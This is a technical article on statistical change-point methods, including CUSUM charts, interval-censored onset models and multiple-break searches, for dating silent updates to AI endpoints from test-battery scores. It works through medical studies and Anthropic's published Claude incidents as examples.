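As an example, take an endpoint that refused 90% of the harmful requests in a battery. A check on day 0 shows the old version and a check on day 10 shows the new one. Other endpoints that received the same kind of update lost 0.5 points a day afterwards. On day 10 this endpoint refuses 87%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. If the event happened on day t, the expected reading is 90 − 0.5 × (10 − t), which equals 87 for t = 4. The reading's error of 1.5 points corresponds to three days. If the hazard is constant and low, the distribution is a bell curve centred on day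 4 and cut off at days 0 and 10:

| Days | Probability with a kink | Probability with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 18% | 20% |
| 2–4 | 28% | 20% |
| 4–6 | 28% | 20% |
| 6–8 | 18% | 20% |
| 8–10 | 8% | 20% |

The last column is flat because a jump on any of the ten days would produce the same reading on day 10. The kink helps a little because extrapolation can date a kink inside a gap, and the other endpoints supply the slope needed to extrapolate. Another run of the battery on day 5, between the two checks, would have helped to date a jump as well.

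The distribution is often much flatter than this. Suppose a patient in the Huntington's study had a bracket of one year and a word-reading score with noise of 5 points. The extra decline by the end of the bracket would be at most 2.07 points. Even if the score then matched the earliest possible onset perfectly, that date would be only 9% more likely than the latest one. Data from hundreds of people allowed the study to measure the average acceleration precisely, but would barely help to date this patient's onset.

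The hazard adds little information about when in the bracket the event occurred. Zhan and colleagues hold each person's scores at their last observed values until the next visit, so a poor score at V raises the chance that onset comes before U but makes no week in the bracket much more likely than another. With AI endpoints, the hazard matters mainly when brackets are long. At 0.86 changes a year, the density of the first change falls by less than 2% over a week and by 58% over a year.

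### When the trajectory is the only evidence

The Huntington's study gets its bracket from an examiner and its trajectory from cognitive scores, but sometimes there is no examiner to provide a bracket. Most US states collect the viral loads of people with HIV but typically do not record when treatment began. Zhang, Robertson and colleagues estimated the start of treatment from the viral loads alone in *Inferring the Timing of Antiretroviral Therapy by Zero-Inflated Random Change Point Models* (2025).

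A random change-point model gives each person a separate break date and assumes that these dates come from a common distribution. Van den Hout, Muniz-Terrera and Matthews (2013) explain in *Change point models for cognitive tests using semi-parametric maximum likelihood* that the model estimates a few parameters of that distribution instead of estimating each person's date separately, so people with many readings help to date the changes of people with few. They applied the model to mental decline in very old Swedes in the years before death.

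The HIV model works as follows. Before treatment, the logarithm of a person's viral load follows a straight line, which usually rises. After treatment starts at time τ, it follows

log10(b1·e^(−b2(t − τ)) + b3)

which falls steeply and then levels off. The rate of decline b2 and the levels b1 and b3 vary from person to person. "Zero-inflated" refers to the distribution of τ. A share π of people start treatment on the day of diagnosis, so τ is exactly 0, and the others start after a random delay that follows an exponential distribution.

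The data came from 2,475 people diagnosed between 2005 and 2015 who received care at a large medical centre in the Bronx. Half had five or fewer viral load measurements. About 60% of measurements were below the detection limit, so they showed only that the load was low. The model estimated that 31% of people started treatment at diagnosis, or 32% with a slightly different curve for the decline. The others started about a year later on average.

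To check the method, Zhang and colleagues simulated 200 data sets of 1,000 people for each version of the model. With 60% of the readings below the limit, the model estimated the share at 34% when the true value was 31%, and at 29% when it was 32%. The parameter for the delay was off by 11% in one version and 6% in the other. Some estimates of how much people differ from each other were much worse, including one of 1.20 when the true value was 0.49.

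These figures all describe the population. For individual patients, the researchers compared their estimated dates with those from a simple rule, not with recorded start dates. The rule puts the start of treatment at the last reading before a sharp fall in viral load. In the nine patients they plotted, the two methods generally agreed when the fall was sharp and the readings were well timed. In two patients, the rule gave an earlier date. Zhang and colleagues take such differences as a sign that their model does better with sparse data. That is plausible, but nobody can tell which method was closer without the true dates.

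A proper test needs patients with known start dates. *Imputing HIV treatment start dates from routine laboratory data in South Africa* estimated start dates with a rule based on the laboratory tests that patients have before treatment, and compared the estimates with known dates in data on more than 80,000 adults. An estimate counted as correct if it was within a six-month window. Anyone dating changes in AI systems from battery scores alone could run the same kind of test on updates that the provider had announced, with the dates hidden from the change-point model.

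Having few readings per person is another weakness. Xiong, Agboola and Luo (2025), in *Estimating a change-point of baseline age in the longitudinal trajectories of biomarkers*, warn that finding a change within each person's own follow-up takes long studies with many readings before and after it. If a person has five viral loads and three are undetectable, only two measured values remain for locating a break. The estimated date then depends mostly on the assumed curve and the common distribution, and it will move if either is wrong.

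### Endpoints and customers as patients

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an application of either kind of model to AI systems. The translation is easy to write down, though:

| | Huntington's study | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A carrier of the gene | An endpoint, or one customer's installation |
| Event | Onset of the disease | An update or an added tool |
| Check | Examination of movement | A probe or a version string |
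| Trajectory | Cognitive test scores | Battery scores |
| Personal deviation | Scores above average throughout | Refuses more than average throughout |

A version string is the model name that a service returns with each reply. It is convenient to check because it requires no extra queries, but it changes only if the provider chooses to change it. A probe can also detect changes that the provider doesn't announce.

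The model may suit data on customers better than data on endpoints. For example, a company might sell a support chatbot to 500 businesses, each of which can connect it to a customer database at any time. Every month, the company saves each customer's settings and runs a short safety battery on each installation, but it keeps no log of changes. The settings give a one-month bracket for each connection, and the model could estimate how much refusals fall afterwards on average. Some customers connect the database on the day they sign up, so the zero-inflated distribution from the HIV study would suit them. If many others connected it in the week when the company advertised the feature, midpoints would be as misleading as they were for the growth spurts.

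The method can help here because there are many customers with only a few readings each. Somebody who monitors one endpoint every hour doesn't need it, because the probe already dates the change to within an hour and an ordinary segmented regression can estimate the change.

The published data on commercial endpoints are still too limited. Chauvin and colleagues monitored endpoints hourly and found suspected changes at 29 of them. Those changes would supply the brackets, but the team collected log probabilities, not battery scores, so there are no trajectories to go with them. Twenty-nine is also a small sample. Xiong and colleagues ran simulations in which they estimated a single age at which a brain measure starts to worsen faster. Their results were poor with 100 people and nearly unbiased with more than 200, but their model is different enough that these figures are only a rough guide.

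Some features of the medical model need adjusting:

- Refusal and pass rates have a ceiling at 100%. van den Hout and colleagues had the same difficulty with a memory test scored from 0 to 30, and replaced the normal distribution with versions of the binomial.
- Endpoints differ in how noisy they are, as Leshin and colleagues found. The Huntington's model gives everyone the same amount of noise, so an unstable endpoint would have too much influence on the result.
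- A positive check may not mean that behaviour changed. The hosting company Parasail set off an alarm by moving to other hardware. If a third of the alarms were like that, an average drop of 12 points after the real updates would look like a drop of 8. van den Hout and colleagues describe a model with a separate group of subjects that never change, which could absorb such cases.

Behaviour can also change long after the event that the check detects, as when a model's reasoning hides the effect of new weights until the provider shortens that reasoning. If such delays vary by more than about half the time between battery runs, the robustness test suggests that the anchored model will give poor estimates. The analyst should then let the break date differ from the event date, as in a random change-point model, and use the event only as a limit. *Jointly modeling time-to-event and longitudinal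 data with individual-specific change points* (2024) does this for tumours that shrink under treatment and then grow again. Each patient's change point can fall at any time up to disease progression. For an AI update, the event would instead set the earliest possible break date, since an update cannot affect behaviour before it happens.

### One update, many endpoints

One person's onset of Huntington's disease does not cause another's, but updates to different endpoints can share a cause. The 131 endpoints on which Chauvin and colleagues tested their border inputs served 78 models from 34 providers, so many shared a model or a provider. If a provider replaces its serving software overnight, twenty endpoints may change together, yet the likelihood multiplies their contributions as if they were independent.

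Suppose the effect of an update on refusals has a standard deviation of 4 points between updates, and another 4 points between endpoints that get the same update. With twenty separate updates at twenty endpoints, the average effect has a standard error of √((16 + 16)/20), or 1.3 points. If all twenty endpoints get the same update, the standard error is √(16 + 16/20), or 4.1 points, and monitoring a hundred more endpoints at the same provider would barely reduce it. An analyst who has seen only one update cannot estimate how much updates vary, so they cannot tell from the data that 1.3 points is too small.

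The usual remedy is to give the shared update a single date and compute standard errors by resampling whole updates instead of endpoints. Three or four updates are too few for a reliable average, so it is better to report each one separately.

A shared event makes an average effect harder to estimate but the date much easier to find. If all the endpoints changed at the same moment, that moment lies where their brackets overlap. Suppose somebody tests each of seven endpoints once a week. If all seven tests run on Sunday, the brackets are identical and the overlap is a week. If one endpoint is tested each day, the same number of tests narrows the overlap to a day. An analyst who suspects that a provider updates its endpoints together should therefore stagger the tests.

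In practice the brackets may not all overlap, because an update can reach some endpoints later than others. The model then needs a shared release time τ and a delay dᵢ for each endpoint, so that Eᵢ = τ + dᵢ. If F(x) is the probability that a delay is at most x, the likelihood of a release at τ is the product, over all endpoints, of

F(Uᵢ − τ) − F(Vᵢ − τ)

Suppose four endpoints have brackets of days 0–2, 1–3, 1–2 and 3–4. The first three overlap between days 1 and 2, but the last endpoint was still unchanged on day 3. If the delays between the release and each endpoint's change follow an exponential distribution with an average of one day, the most likely release time is day 1. A release half a day later is 57% as likely, and one half a day earlier is 27% as likely. A release after day 2 is impossible because two endpoints had changed by then.

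The estimate depends on the assumed delays. The analyst cannot tell from four brackets whether the average delay was one day or three, and so should try several values or estimate the delays from earlier updates by the same provider. The model also assumes that all four endpoints received the same update, but the brackets alone cannot rule out that the last endpoint received a different one two days later.

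### Tests that follow complaints

Zhan and colleagues assume that the number and timing of visits carry no information about the disease, and their likelihood has no term for why a visit took place when it did. The assumption is reasonable for visits scheduled in advance, but it fails when people who use an AI system run tests because somebody has complained, as they often do.

Skar, Albert and Leitner (2013), in *Towards Estimation of HIV-1 Date of Infection*, used antibody levels in later blood samples to estimate when HIV patients first developed antibodies. In studies that tested people at regular intervals, antibodies appeared on average halfway between the last negative test and the first positive one. Among Swedish patients diagnosed through ordinary health care, they tended to appear much closer to the positive test, likely because people seek a test when they feel ill or think they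 have been exposed.

The effect on a date can be large. Suppose somebody tests a chatbot every 30 days, and users complain two days after any change, which prompts an extra test. A change comes on average 15 days after the last routine test, and the bracket ends about two days after the change. The bracket's midpoint is then about 8.5 days after the routine test, which is 6.5 days too early on average. Integrating over the bracket does not help, because the model still treats every day in it as about equally likely. The model will also tend to underestimate how fast the behaviour changes after the event, because it overestimates how much time has passed since then.

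An extra test prompted by a probe alarm is less of a problem than one prompted by a complaint. The alarm is part of the recorded data, so the model already includes the reason for the test. A complaint depends directly on the change and is usually not in the data.

The simplest remedy is to run the checks on a fixed schedule and use only those scheduled checks to define the brackets. In the example, the bracket would be the full 30 days, which is wide but has the right midpoint on average. The extra test is still useful as a battery reading, provided the analyst records why it took place.

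However, ignoring the timing of the complaint wastes information. If the delay between a change and the first complaint follows an exponential distribution with an average of two days, there is a 63% chance that the change came within the two days before the complaint and a 95% chance that it came within six. This is far more precise than the monthly schedule. But the average delay has to be estimated from earlier changes with known dates, and it will depend on which behaviour changed. Users noticed Grok's "white genocide" replies within hours, but they might take weeks to notice, or never notice, that a chatbot refuses 3% fewer harmful requests.

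## Raising an alarm and dating the change while monitoring continues

The methods described so far search a finished series of readings once for a break. A monitor that raises its own alarms, without waiting for users to complain, searches again after every new reading and stops at the first apparent break. Each search adds another chance of a false alarm. A supremum test accounts for the many dates it tries within one series, but not for repeating the whole search as new readings arrive.

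*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms on streams of graded language-model outputs in which nothing had changed. A rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. A test designed to stay valid however often someone checks it raised one on 3%.

### The CUSUM chart

The classic tool for a live series is the CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Take the system that passes 80% of 200 prompts a day, and suppose its operator wants to know quickly about a drop to 74%. The chart works as follows:

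1. Find the point halfway between the old level and the new one, here 77.
2. Score each reading by how far it falls below that point. A reading of 75 scores 2, and a reading of 81 scores −4.
3. Add the score to a running total W. If the total is negative, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h, here 10 points.

As a formula, this is

W(n) = max(0, W(n − 1) + 77 − y(n))

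where y(n) is the nth reading. In this run, the system changes overnight after day 6:

| Day | Pass rate | Score | Total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 78 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 76 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 82 | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | 79 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | 80 | −3 | 0 |
| 7 | 75 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 73 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 76 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 72 | 5 | 12 (alarm) |

The scores average −3 before the change and 3 after it. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026) explains that without the reset, the total would be far below zero when the change came and would first have to climb back. In this run it would have been −14 on day 6 and still −2 on day 10. After a year of normal readings it would be around −1,100, and the alarm would come a year late.

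The threshold sets how often the chart raises false alarms and how long it takes to detect a real change. If the noise is normally distributed, multiplying a score by δ/σ², here 6/8, gives the log likelihood ratio of the new level to the old one for that reading. The 10-point threshold becomes 7.5, so at the alarm the recent readings are at least e^7.5, or about 1,800, times as likely under the new level as under the old one. The average wait for a false alarm is at least about 1,800 readings, or five years of daily tests. Detecting a real 6-point drop takes roughly 10/3 days, and slightly longer in practice because the total usually overshoots the threshold.

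Raising the threshold by 3 points adds about one day to the detection delay but makes false alarms roughly nine times rarer. This is because the delay grows in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. *Ultimate limits for quickest quantum change-point detection* (2022) illustrates the same trade-off with a coin whose chance of heads rises from 20% to 25%. The same figures could describe a system's failure rate. By the paper's formula, detecting the change takes about 3,000 tosses with a log-likelihood threshold of 22, and about 800 with a threshold of 6, which carries a much higher risk of a false alarm. At 200 prompts a day, those delays would be about 15 days and 4 days.

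A chart tuned to a 6-point drop may take very long to detect a smaller one. If the pass rate falls by 2 points, the scores still average −1, and only a run of unusually low readings can trigger the alarm. In *Who Drifted*, a calibrated detector from the same family controlled false alarms but missed a subtle shift towards leniency. An operator who wants to detect drops of several sizes can run a chart for each, with higher thresholds to offset the added chance of a false alarm.

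### The alarm date and the break date

The alarm in the table came on day 10, but the first reading from the changed system was on day 7, so anybody who searched the release log for day 10 would be checking the wrong day. The last day the total was zero gives a better estimate. That was day 6, so the change probably came between the readings of day 6 and day 7.

*Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) gives the reason. The most likely break date is the one that maximises the sum of all scores after it, which is where the total without resets is lowest. In the table, that total is lowest on day 6, at −14. A grid search gives the same date when both levels are fixed at 80 and 74 instead of estimated from the readings.

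Noise can easily move the last zero. If the reading on day 7 had been 78, the total would have stayed at zero that day and the estimated date would have been a day late, although the alarm would still have come on day 10. A false alarm also has a last zero before it, so a date from the chart is not evidence that the system changed.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose somebody compares each week's readings with the previous week's and raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5%. An unchanged system will produce 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year. Chauvin's log probability study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. Even if the weekly test never misses a real change, the share of alarms that are real is only

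0.86 / (0.86 + 2.6) = 25%

If a test catches half the changes, about 14% of its alarms would be real. Testing every hour at the same 5% level would produce 438 false alarms a year, and about one alarm in 500 would be real. An hourly test would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 92,000 for nine alarms in ten to be real.

The base rate of changes varies between providers. At Fireworks, which had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint-year, 46% of the weekly test's alarms would be correct. At OpenAI, where the study found no suspected changes, nearly every alarm could be false.

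An alarm that is right one time in four still justifies a second test, because it raises the probability of a change that week from 1.6% to 25%. If the second test also uses the 5% level, only 0.13 false alarms a year will pass both tests, and 87% of the confirmed alarms will be real. The second test has to compare fresh readings with stored ones that the first test did not use, since otherwise the same unlucky readings could trigger both. A slow server that stays in use all week could also trigger both.

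### The 12-standard-deviation rule

Chauvin and colleagues had no confirmed changes to tune an alarm on, so they chose a very strict one. Every hour, they computed the distance S between the latest 24 replies and the 24 before them. They took the mean and standard deviation of S over a running window of 100 values. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that mean.

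The first condition guards against false alarms from endpoints that are always noisy. The second matters for very stable endpoints, where even 12 standard deviations may be a tiny shift. But an S of 1.0 means the log probabilities moved by 1 on average, making a typical token about 2.7 times more or less likely. In the laboratory, the same distance measure could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but the field rule would probably have missed many changes that small.

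The rule's false alarm rate is unknown. S may not follow a bell curve, under which a deviation of 12 standard deviations would almost never occur by chance. Successive values of S also share almost all their replies, so they rise and fall together. A large S also doesn't guarantee a change that users would notice. One alarm came from an endpoint at the provider Chutes where the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not. The researchers attributed this to a superficial change in how the model splits text into tokens.

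The two windows also delay the alarm. After a sudden change, S rises as new replies fill the later window, peaks after 24 hours, when that window contains only new replies, and falls back over the next 24. S passes 1.0 after about six hours if its peak would be 4, and after about 20 hours if its peak would be 1.2. The best estimate of the break date is therefore 24 hours before the peak, regardless of when the alarm is raised. The rise in S can also prevent an alarm altogether. S has to exceed 12 times the standard deviation over the running window, and if that window includes the most recent hours, the rising values inflate the standard deviation.

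Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM as an alternative but have not tried it. It would suit this problem because it adds up small shifts that persist, whereas the windows drop data after two days.

### Why an alarm distorts the interval

Every CUSUM alarm, true or false, comes with an apparent drop, because the alarm occurs only when recent readings are low. Bai's interval around the break date can therefore mislead when it comes from a segmented regression fitted to the readings up to the alarm. In the ten-day run, the interval is about three days either way. But an unchanged system will eventually produce four readings like the last four in the table, and these would give an equally convincing interval even though there was no change to date.

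The same problem affects real changes, but less severely. Suppose the true drop is 3 points. The scores then average zero, and the alarm comes when noise has made several readings in a row too low. If the apparent drop at that moment is 5 points, Bai's interval is too narrow by a factor of (5/3)², or 2.8, because its width is inversely proportional to the square of the estimated drop.

Continuing to test for a week after the alarm gives an unbiased estimate of the new level and exposes most false alarms, because the new readings played no part in triggering the alarm. It does little to narrow down the date of the change.

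### Confidence sets after an alarm

Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, solve this problem for almost any alarm rule. Their basic method needs to know how readings behave before the change. Like Eo and Morley's likelihood ratio sets, it inverts a test, here for every date up to the alarm:

1. For a candidate date t, the first day of new behaviour, look at the readings just before it. Find the stretch ending the day before t that most favours the new level over the old one. A high likelihood ratio suggests that the change came earlier.
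2. Do the reverse for the readings from t onwards, and find the stretch starting at t that most favours the old level. A high ratio suggests that the change came later. Call the larger of the two ratios M.
3. Simulate many series with no change, run the same alarm rule on each, and let r be the share that reach day t without an alarm.
4. Keep t if M is less than 2/(αr), where α is the accepted error rate, such as 0.1 for a 90% set.

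In the ten-day run, false alarms are so rare that r is practically 1, and the limit for M is 20, which is 4 points on the scale of the table's scores. Day 5 fails because the readings of days 5 and 6 together lie 5 points on the old side of 77. Day 9 fails because those of days 7 and 8 together lie 6 points on the new side. Days 6, 7 and 8 pass, so they form the 90% set for the day of the first new reading.

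The guarantee covers only alarms that come after a real change, where at least 90% of the sets contain the true date. Saha and Ramdas prove that no method can guarantee this for all alarms if the alarm rule is certain to go off eventually, as CUSUM is. The readings before a change are the same whether or not a change is coming, so a false alarm can always come first, and a set that ends at the alarm cannot contain a later date. If only one alarm in four is real, a 90% set will contain the date of a real change for roughly 22% of all alarms.

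Some alarm rules limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which makes an unconditional guarantee possible, but they react slowly. In Saha and Ramdas's simulations, one such rule took 111 readings to detect a change that came after 100 readings, and 514 to detect one that came after 500. CUSUM took about 13 in both cases. The slower rule never resets its total, so the readings after a change must first offset everything it accumulated while the system was normal.

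The main simulations used a jump as large as the standard deviation of the noise, or about a 3-point drop in the 200-prompt example. With a change at reading 100 and a coverage target of 90%, the sets contained the true date 95% of the time and held 12 dates on average. A second version, which sets the limit for M by simulating series with a change at each candidate date, produced sets that contained the true date 91% of the time and held 10 dates on average. When the method was given only a range for each level, the sets grew to about 24 dates, and the alarm took 23 readings instead of 13.

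An older method by Yanhong Wu builds its interval from the times when a CUSUM total was zero. In simulations with smaller jumps and a 90% target, these intervals contained the true date only 77 to 84% of the time, compared with about 90% for the newer method. They were also slightly larger.

A long wait before the change makes the date less precise. With the same CUSUM threshold, the set averaged 13 dates when the change came at reading 500 and 22 when it came at reading 20,000. Few unchanged series reach reading 20,000 without a false alarm, so r is small and the limit for M is high. The threshold should therefore suit the expected length of monitoring.

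The first version requires independent readings but assumes little about the new behaviour. If the old behaviour is known only roughly, the method also requires one of the possible old behaviours to be a worst case, meaning the one that sets off false alarms soonest. An analyst can estimate the old behaviour fairly well from a few months of stable readings, but the guarantee does not cover errors in that estimate.

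*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) presents a method that dates a change without a description of the system's behaviour before or after it. The method requires only that the readings before the change be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, and likewise those after it. It ranks the readings and checks for orderings that would be unlikely without a change. When a stream of handwritten 3s switched to 7s at image 400, the method's 90% confidence set ran from 395 to 400.

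The earliest point in such a set is useful on its own as a lower bound on when the change happened. In a simulated bottling line that switched from white wine to red at bottle 400, the method identified the first 386 bottles as white with 90% confidence. Someone with a year of saved test results could use the same bound to decide which results describe the old system.

### When replies depend on earlier ones

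A fixed battery sent in fresh conversations meets these assumptions fairly closely, but live traffic does not. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that a deployed model's outputs form a dependent process. Users adjust their next prompt in response to the last reply, and tools feed results back into the conversation. The order of the replies therefore carries information, which makes exchangeability hard to defend.

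Suppose a chatbot refuses 5% of requests that follow an answer but 40% of those that follow a refusal, because people rephrase and try again. Overall, it refuses 1 request in 13. If refusals were independent, the chance that any given five consecutive requests are all refused would be about 1 in 370,000, but with this dependence it is about 1 in 500. A CUSUM chart that treats each reply as independent will therefore raise false alarms whenever a few users keep rephrasing refused requests.

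Xie recommends looking for a change in the distribution of each score given what came before it. In the example, the chart would compare each reply with the refusal rate expected after the previous one, either 5% or 40%. This can also reveal changes that are hard to see in the average. If refusals after a refusal rise from 40% to 60% and nothing else changes, the overall refusal rate rises only from 7.7% to 11.1%. But only replies that follow a refusal help detect this change, so the chart needs a lot of traffic.

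Xie's article discusses principles without experiments, but Saha and Ramdas simulated a simple case in which each reading was 0 or 1 and depended on the one before. The simulation-based version of their method produced sets of about 23 dates that contained the true date 91 to 92% of the time, with a delay of 32 to 35 readings. They gave the method the exact form of the dependence. For a real chatbot, someone would have to estimate it from earlier traffic, and conversations depend on much more than the previous reply.

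Xie also points out that after a real change, the old calibration may no longer apply and somebody has to rebuild it. The confidence set helps decide which readings to use. In the ten-day run, the first new reading came no later than day 8, so the readings from day 8 onwards can start the new baseline. The average of only three readings has a standard error of 1.6 points, more than half the 3-point distance between either level and the halfway point. Until more readings arrive, the restarted chart could drift towards a false alarm or miss a second change, so this is a good time to run the battery more often.

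## Several changes, partial rollouts and gradual shifts

The calculations so far mostly assume that a system changes once, for all traffic at the same moment. Real incidents often don't fit these assumptions. Anthropic has published the true dates for two of them, one in Claude Code in 2026 and one in its Claude models in 2025, so we can work out which date a monitor would have given.

Anthropic did not publish daily scores, so this section uses a hypothetical monitor. It sends the usual 200 prompts a day to a system that normally passes 80% of them, so the daily pass rate has a standard deviation of 2.83 percentage points.

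### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding assistant. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes lay behind weeks of complaints that it had become worse. The last column of the table is an assumption about how much each change lowered the monitor's average pass rate:

| Change | In force | Traffic it reached | Assumed effect |
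|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users who kept the default | −4 points |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions left idle for over an hour | −2 points |
| System prompt limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Sessions with the new prompt | −3 points |

Each change began and ended, so there were six breaks in 47 days. The segments between them lasted 22, 12, 3, 6 and 4 days.

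Only the effect of the system prompt has a published basis. One of Anthropic's evaluations showed a 3% drop, taken here to mean 3 percentage points. The prompt was in force for four days, in which the monitor would have sent 800 prompts. The standard error of their pass rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 800), or 1.41 points, so even if the old level is known exactly,

z = 3 / 1.41 = 2.1

This would be moderately good evidence for someone who had suspected those four days in advance. Someone searching for the date needs a z of about 3, the square root of the supremum test's threshold of 8.86. Sixty days of readings contain 57 four-day windows, and about two of them would deviate this much by chance in an unchanged system. The monitor would need about 650 prompts a day to have an 80% chance of passing the threshold.

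A monitor that always tested the newest model would have had another problem, because Anthropic shipped the prompt on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, reports that Claude Code's typical daily pass rate on a set of real programming tasks rose from about 54% to about 65% with that release. (Brown sells access to competing models, but this result favours Anthropic.) A 3-point loss on the same day would only have made the gain look slightly smaller. Brown gives each model version its own baseline, which is sensible for a release with a known date but can't separate two changes that started together. The only separate sign of the faulty prompt would be a small rise on 20 April, when Anthropic removed it.

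Anthropic's staff struggled to trace the problems even though they had the release records. They started investigating in early March, but at first they could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback or reproduce the problems in their own use of the product or in their evaluations. The prompt had passed several weeks of internal tests. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the bug, partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that employees were using different builds from customers.

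An outsider's test battery could easily have missed these changes too. Fresh conversations would never trigger a bug that appears only after an hour of inactivity, and a test that sets the reasoning effort explicitly would not detect a new default. A battery sent through Anthropic's API would have missed all three changes, because none of them affected the API.

### What a single-break search would find

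Suppose, generously, that the battery does reproduce all three effects, and that it runs on Opus 4.6 from 2 February to 19 May. That gives 30 days before the first change, the 47 days of the incident and 30 days after it. To see what the search does under the best conditions, leave out the noise, so that the pass rate is exactly 80% at first, 76% from 4 March, 74% from 26 March, and so on. A single break then reduces the squared error by these amounts:

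| Trial break date | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| 4 March | 115 |
| 26 March | 0 |
| 7 April | 111 |
| 10 April | 119 |
| 16 April | 86 |
| 20 April | 115 |

The best-fitting date is 10 April, with an average of 77.5% before it and 79.7% after it. The search would therefore show Claude Code improving by about 2 points on 10 April, and would not show that anything had gone wrong in March. With real noise, 4 March, 7 April or 20 April could easily have fit best instead. An inverted likelihood ratio test at the 95% level would keep about 45 of the 106 possible dates, one group around early March and another from early April to early May.

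*Structural Breaks in Time Series* explains that fitting a single break to a series with several finds whichever one reduces the squared error most, and that two breaks are hard to detect with a single-break test if the level after the second is the same as the level before the first. Such a test can therefore miss a change that somebody later reverses.

The same search does well on the readings up to 6 April, before the reversals. It dates the drop to 4 March, with an interval of about four days either way, and estimates its size at 4.7 points. Waiting for a longer series may therefore give a worse answer.

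### Claude in August 2025

The second incident involved one fault that affected a small share of traffic and then grew. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began misrouting some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long inputs. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a third-party summary of the company's account, puts the initial share at about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, increased that share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's official incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), gives 4 September as the end date.

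Nobody has published how much worse the misrouted replies were. Assume that they failed 30 percentage points more often. The average pass rate then fell by 0.008 × 30 = 0.24 points at first, and by 0.16 × 30 = 4.8 points at the peak. The formula for the half-width, 11p(1 − p)/(δ²r), gives

- 0.24 points: 11 × 0.16 / (0.0024² × 200) ≈ 1,530 days, or more than four years
- 4.8 points: 11 × 0.16 / (0.048² × 200) ≈ 3.8 days

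In the 24 days before the load-balancing change, the monitor would have sent 4,800 prompts. About 38 of them would have gone to the wrong servers, causing 11 or 12 extra failures. Chance alone moves the number of failures by about 28 in either direction.

Any break the monitor found would therefore mark the amplification on 29 August, more than three weeks after the fault began. An engineer who searched the release log around that date would find the load-balancing change and might reverse it. The average would then recover, but the routing error would continue for 0.8% of requests.

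Even four days is optimistic, because 16% was the share in the worst hour. If that share had held for the six days from 29 August to 4 September, the drop would have had a z of 4.2. If the average share over those days was half as high, z would be 2.1, the same as for the Claude Code prompt.

Two other bugs overlapped with this one. InfoQ describes a misconfiguration that corrupted output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on 25–28 August and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September, and a compiler fault that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. For Sonnet 4, a break fitted in late August could therefore have mixed the effects of two faults. Anthropic's evaluations again missed the damage, partly because, the company said, "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). A pass rate doesn't record mistakes that the model fixes along the way, so a count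 of mistakes might have revealed more.

### Fitting several breaks at once

The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search for a break date to any number of breaks. Their method fits a separate level (or line) to each segment and chooses the set of dates with the smallest total squared error. Testing every possible set quickly becomes impractical. In the 107-day Claude Code example, there are about 1.7 billion ways to place six breaks. Bai and Perron avoid this with dynamic programming, which builds the answer from smaller ones:

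1. Compute the squared error of every possible segment, from each starting day to each later day. For 107 readings there are only 5,778 segments.
2. For each day t, find the best single break in the readings up to t, and store the result.
3. To find the best two breaks up to t, try each day s for the second one. Add the stored one-break error up to s to the error of the segment from s to t, and keep the smallest total.
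4. Continue in the same way for three breaks, four breaks and so on.

A simpler alternative, binary segmentation, finds the best single break, splits the series there and searches each part again. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) points out that this approach applies a test designed for one break to segments that may contain several. In the Claude Code example, the first split falls on 10 April and the second on 4 March. Bai corrects for this problem by re-estimating each date using only the readings between the neighbouring breaks. This moves the 10 April break to 7 April, when Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort.

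An analyst also has to decide how many breaks to allow. Each extra break reduces the squared error, even when it only fits noise, so a new break is usually kept only if it reduces the error by at least a set amount, called a penalty. A common choice is 2σ² ln n, where n is the number of readings. Here it is 2 × 8 × ln 107, or about 75.

A temporary drop needs two breaks, one at each end, and adding them is justified only if they reduce the squared error by at least about 150. For a drop of δ points that lasts L days, the reduction is roughly L × δ². The Claude Code prompt change, a 3-point drop over four days, gives only 4 × 3² = 36. A 3-point drop would have to last 17 days to justify two breaks, and a four-day drop would have to exceed 6 points. Detecting the prompt change under this penalty would take more than 800 prompts a day.

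The penalised fit to the whole example keeps two breaks, on 4 March and 7 April, with a drop of 4.7 points between them. This is much better than the single-break answer. It gets the longest episode right but misses the other four breaks. With real noise, each date would be uncertain by four or five days.

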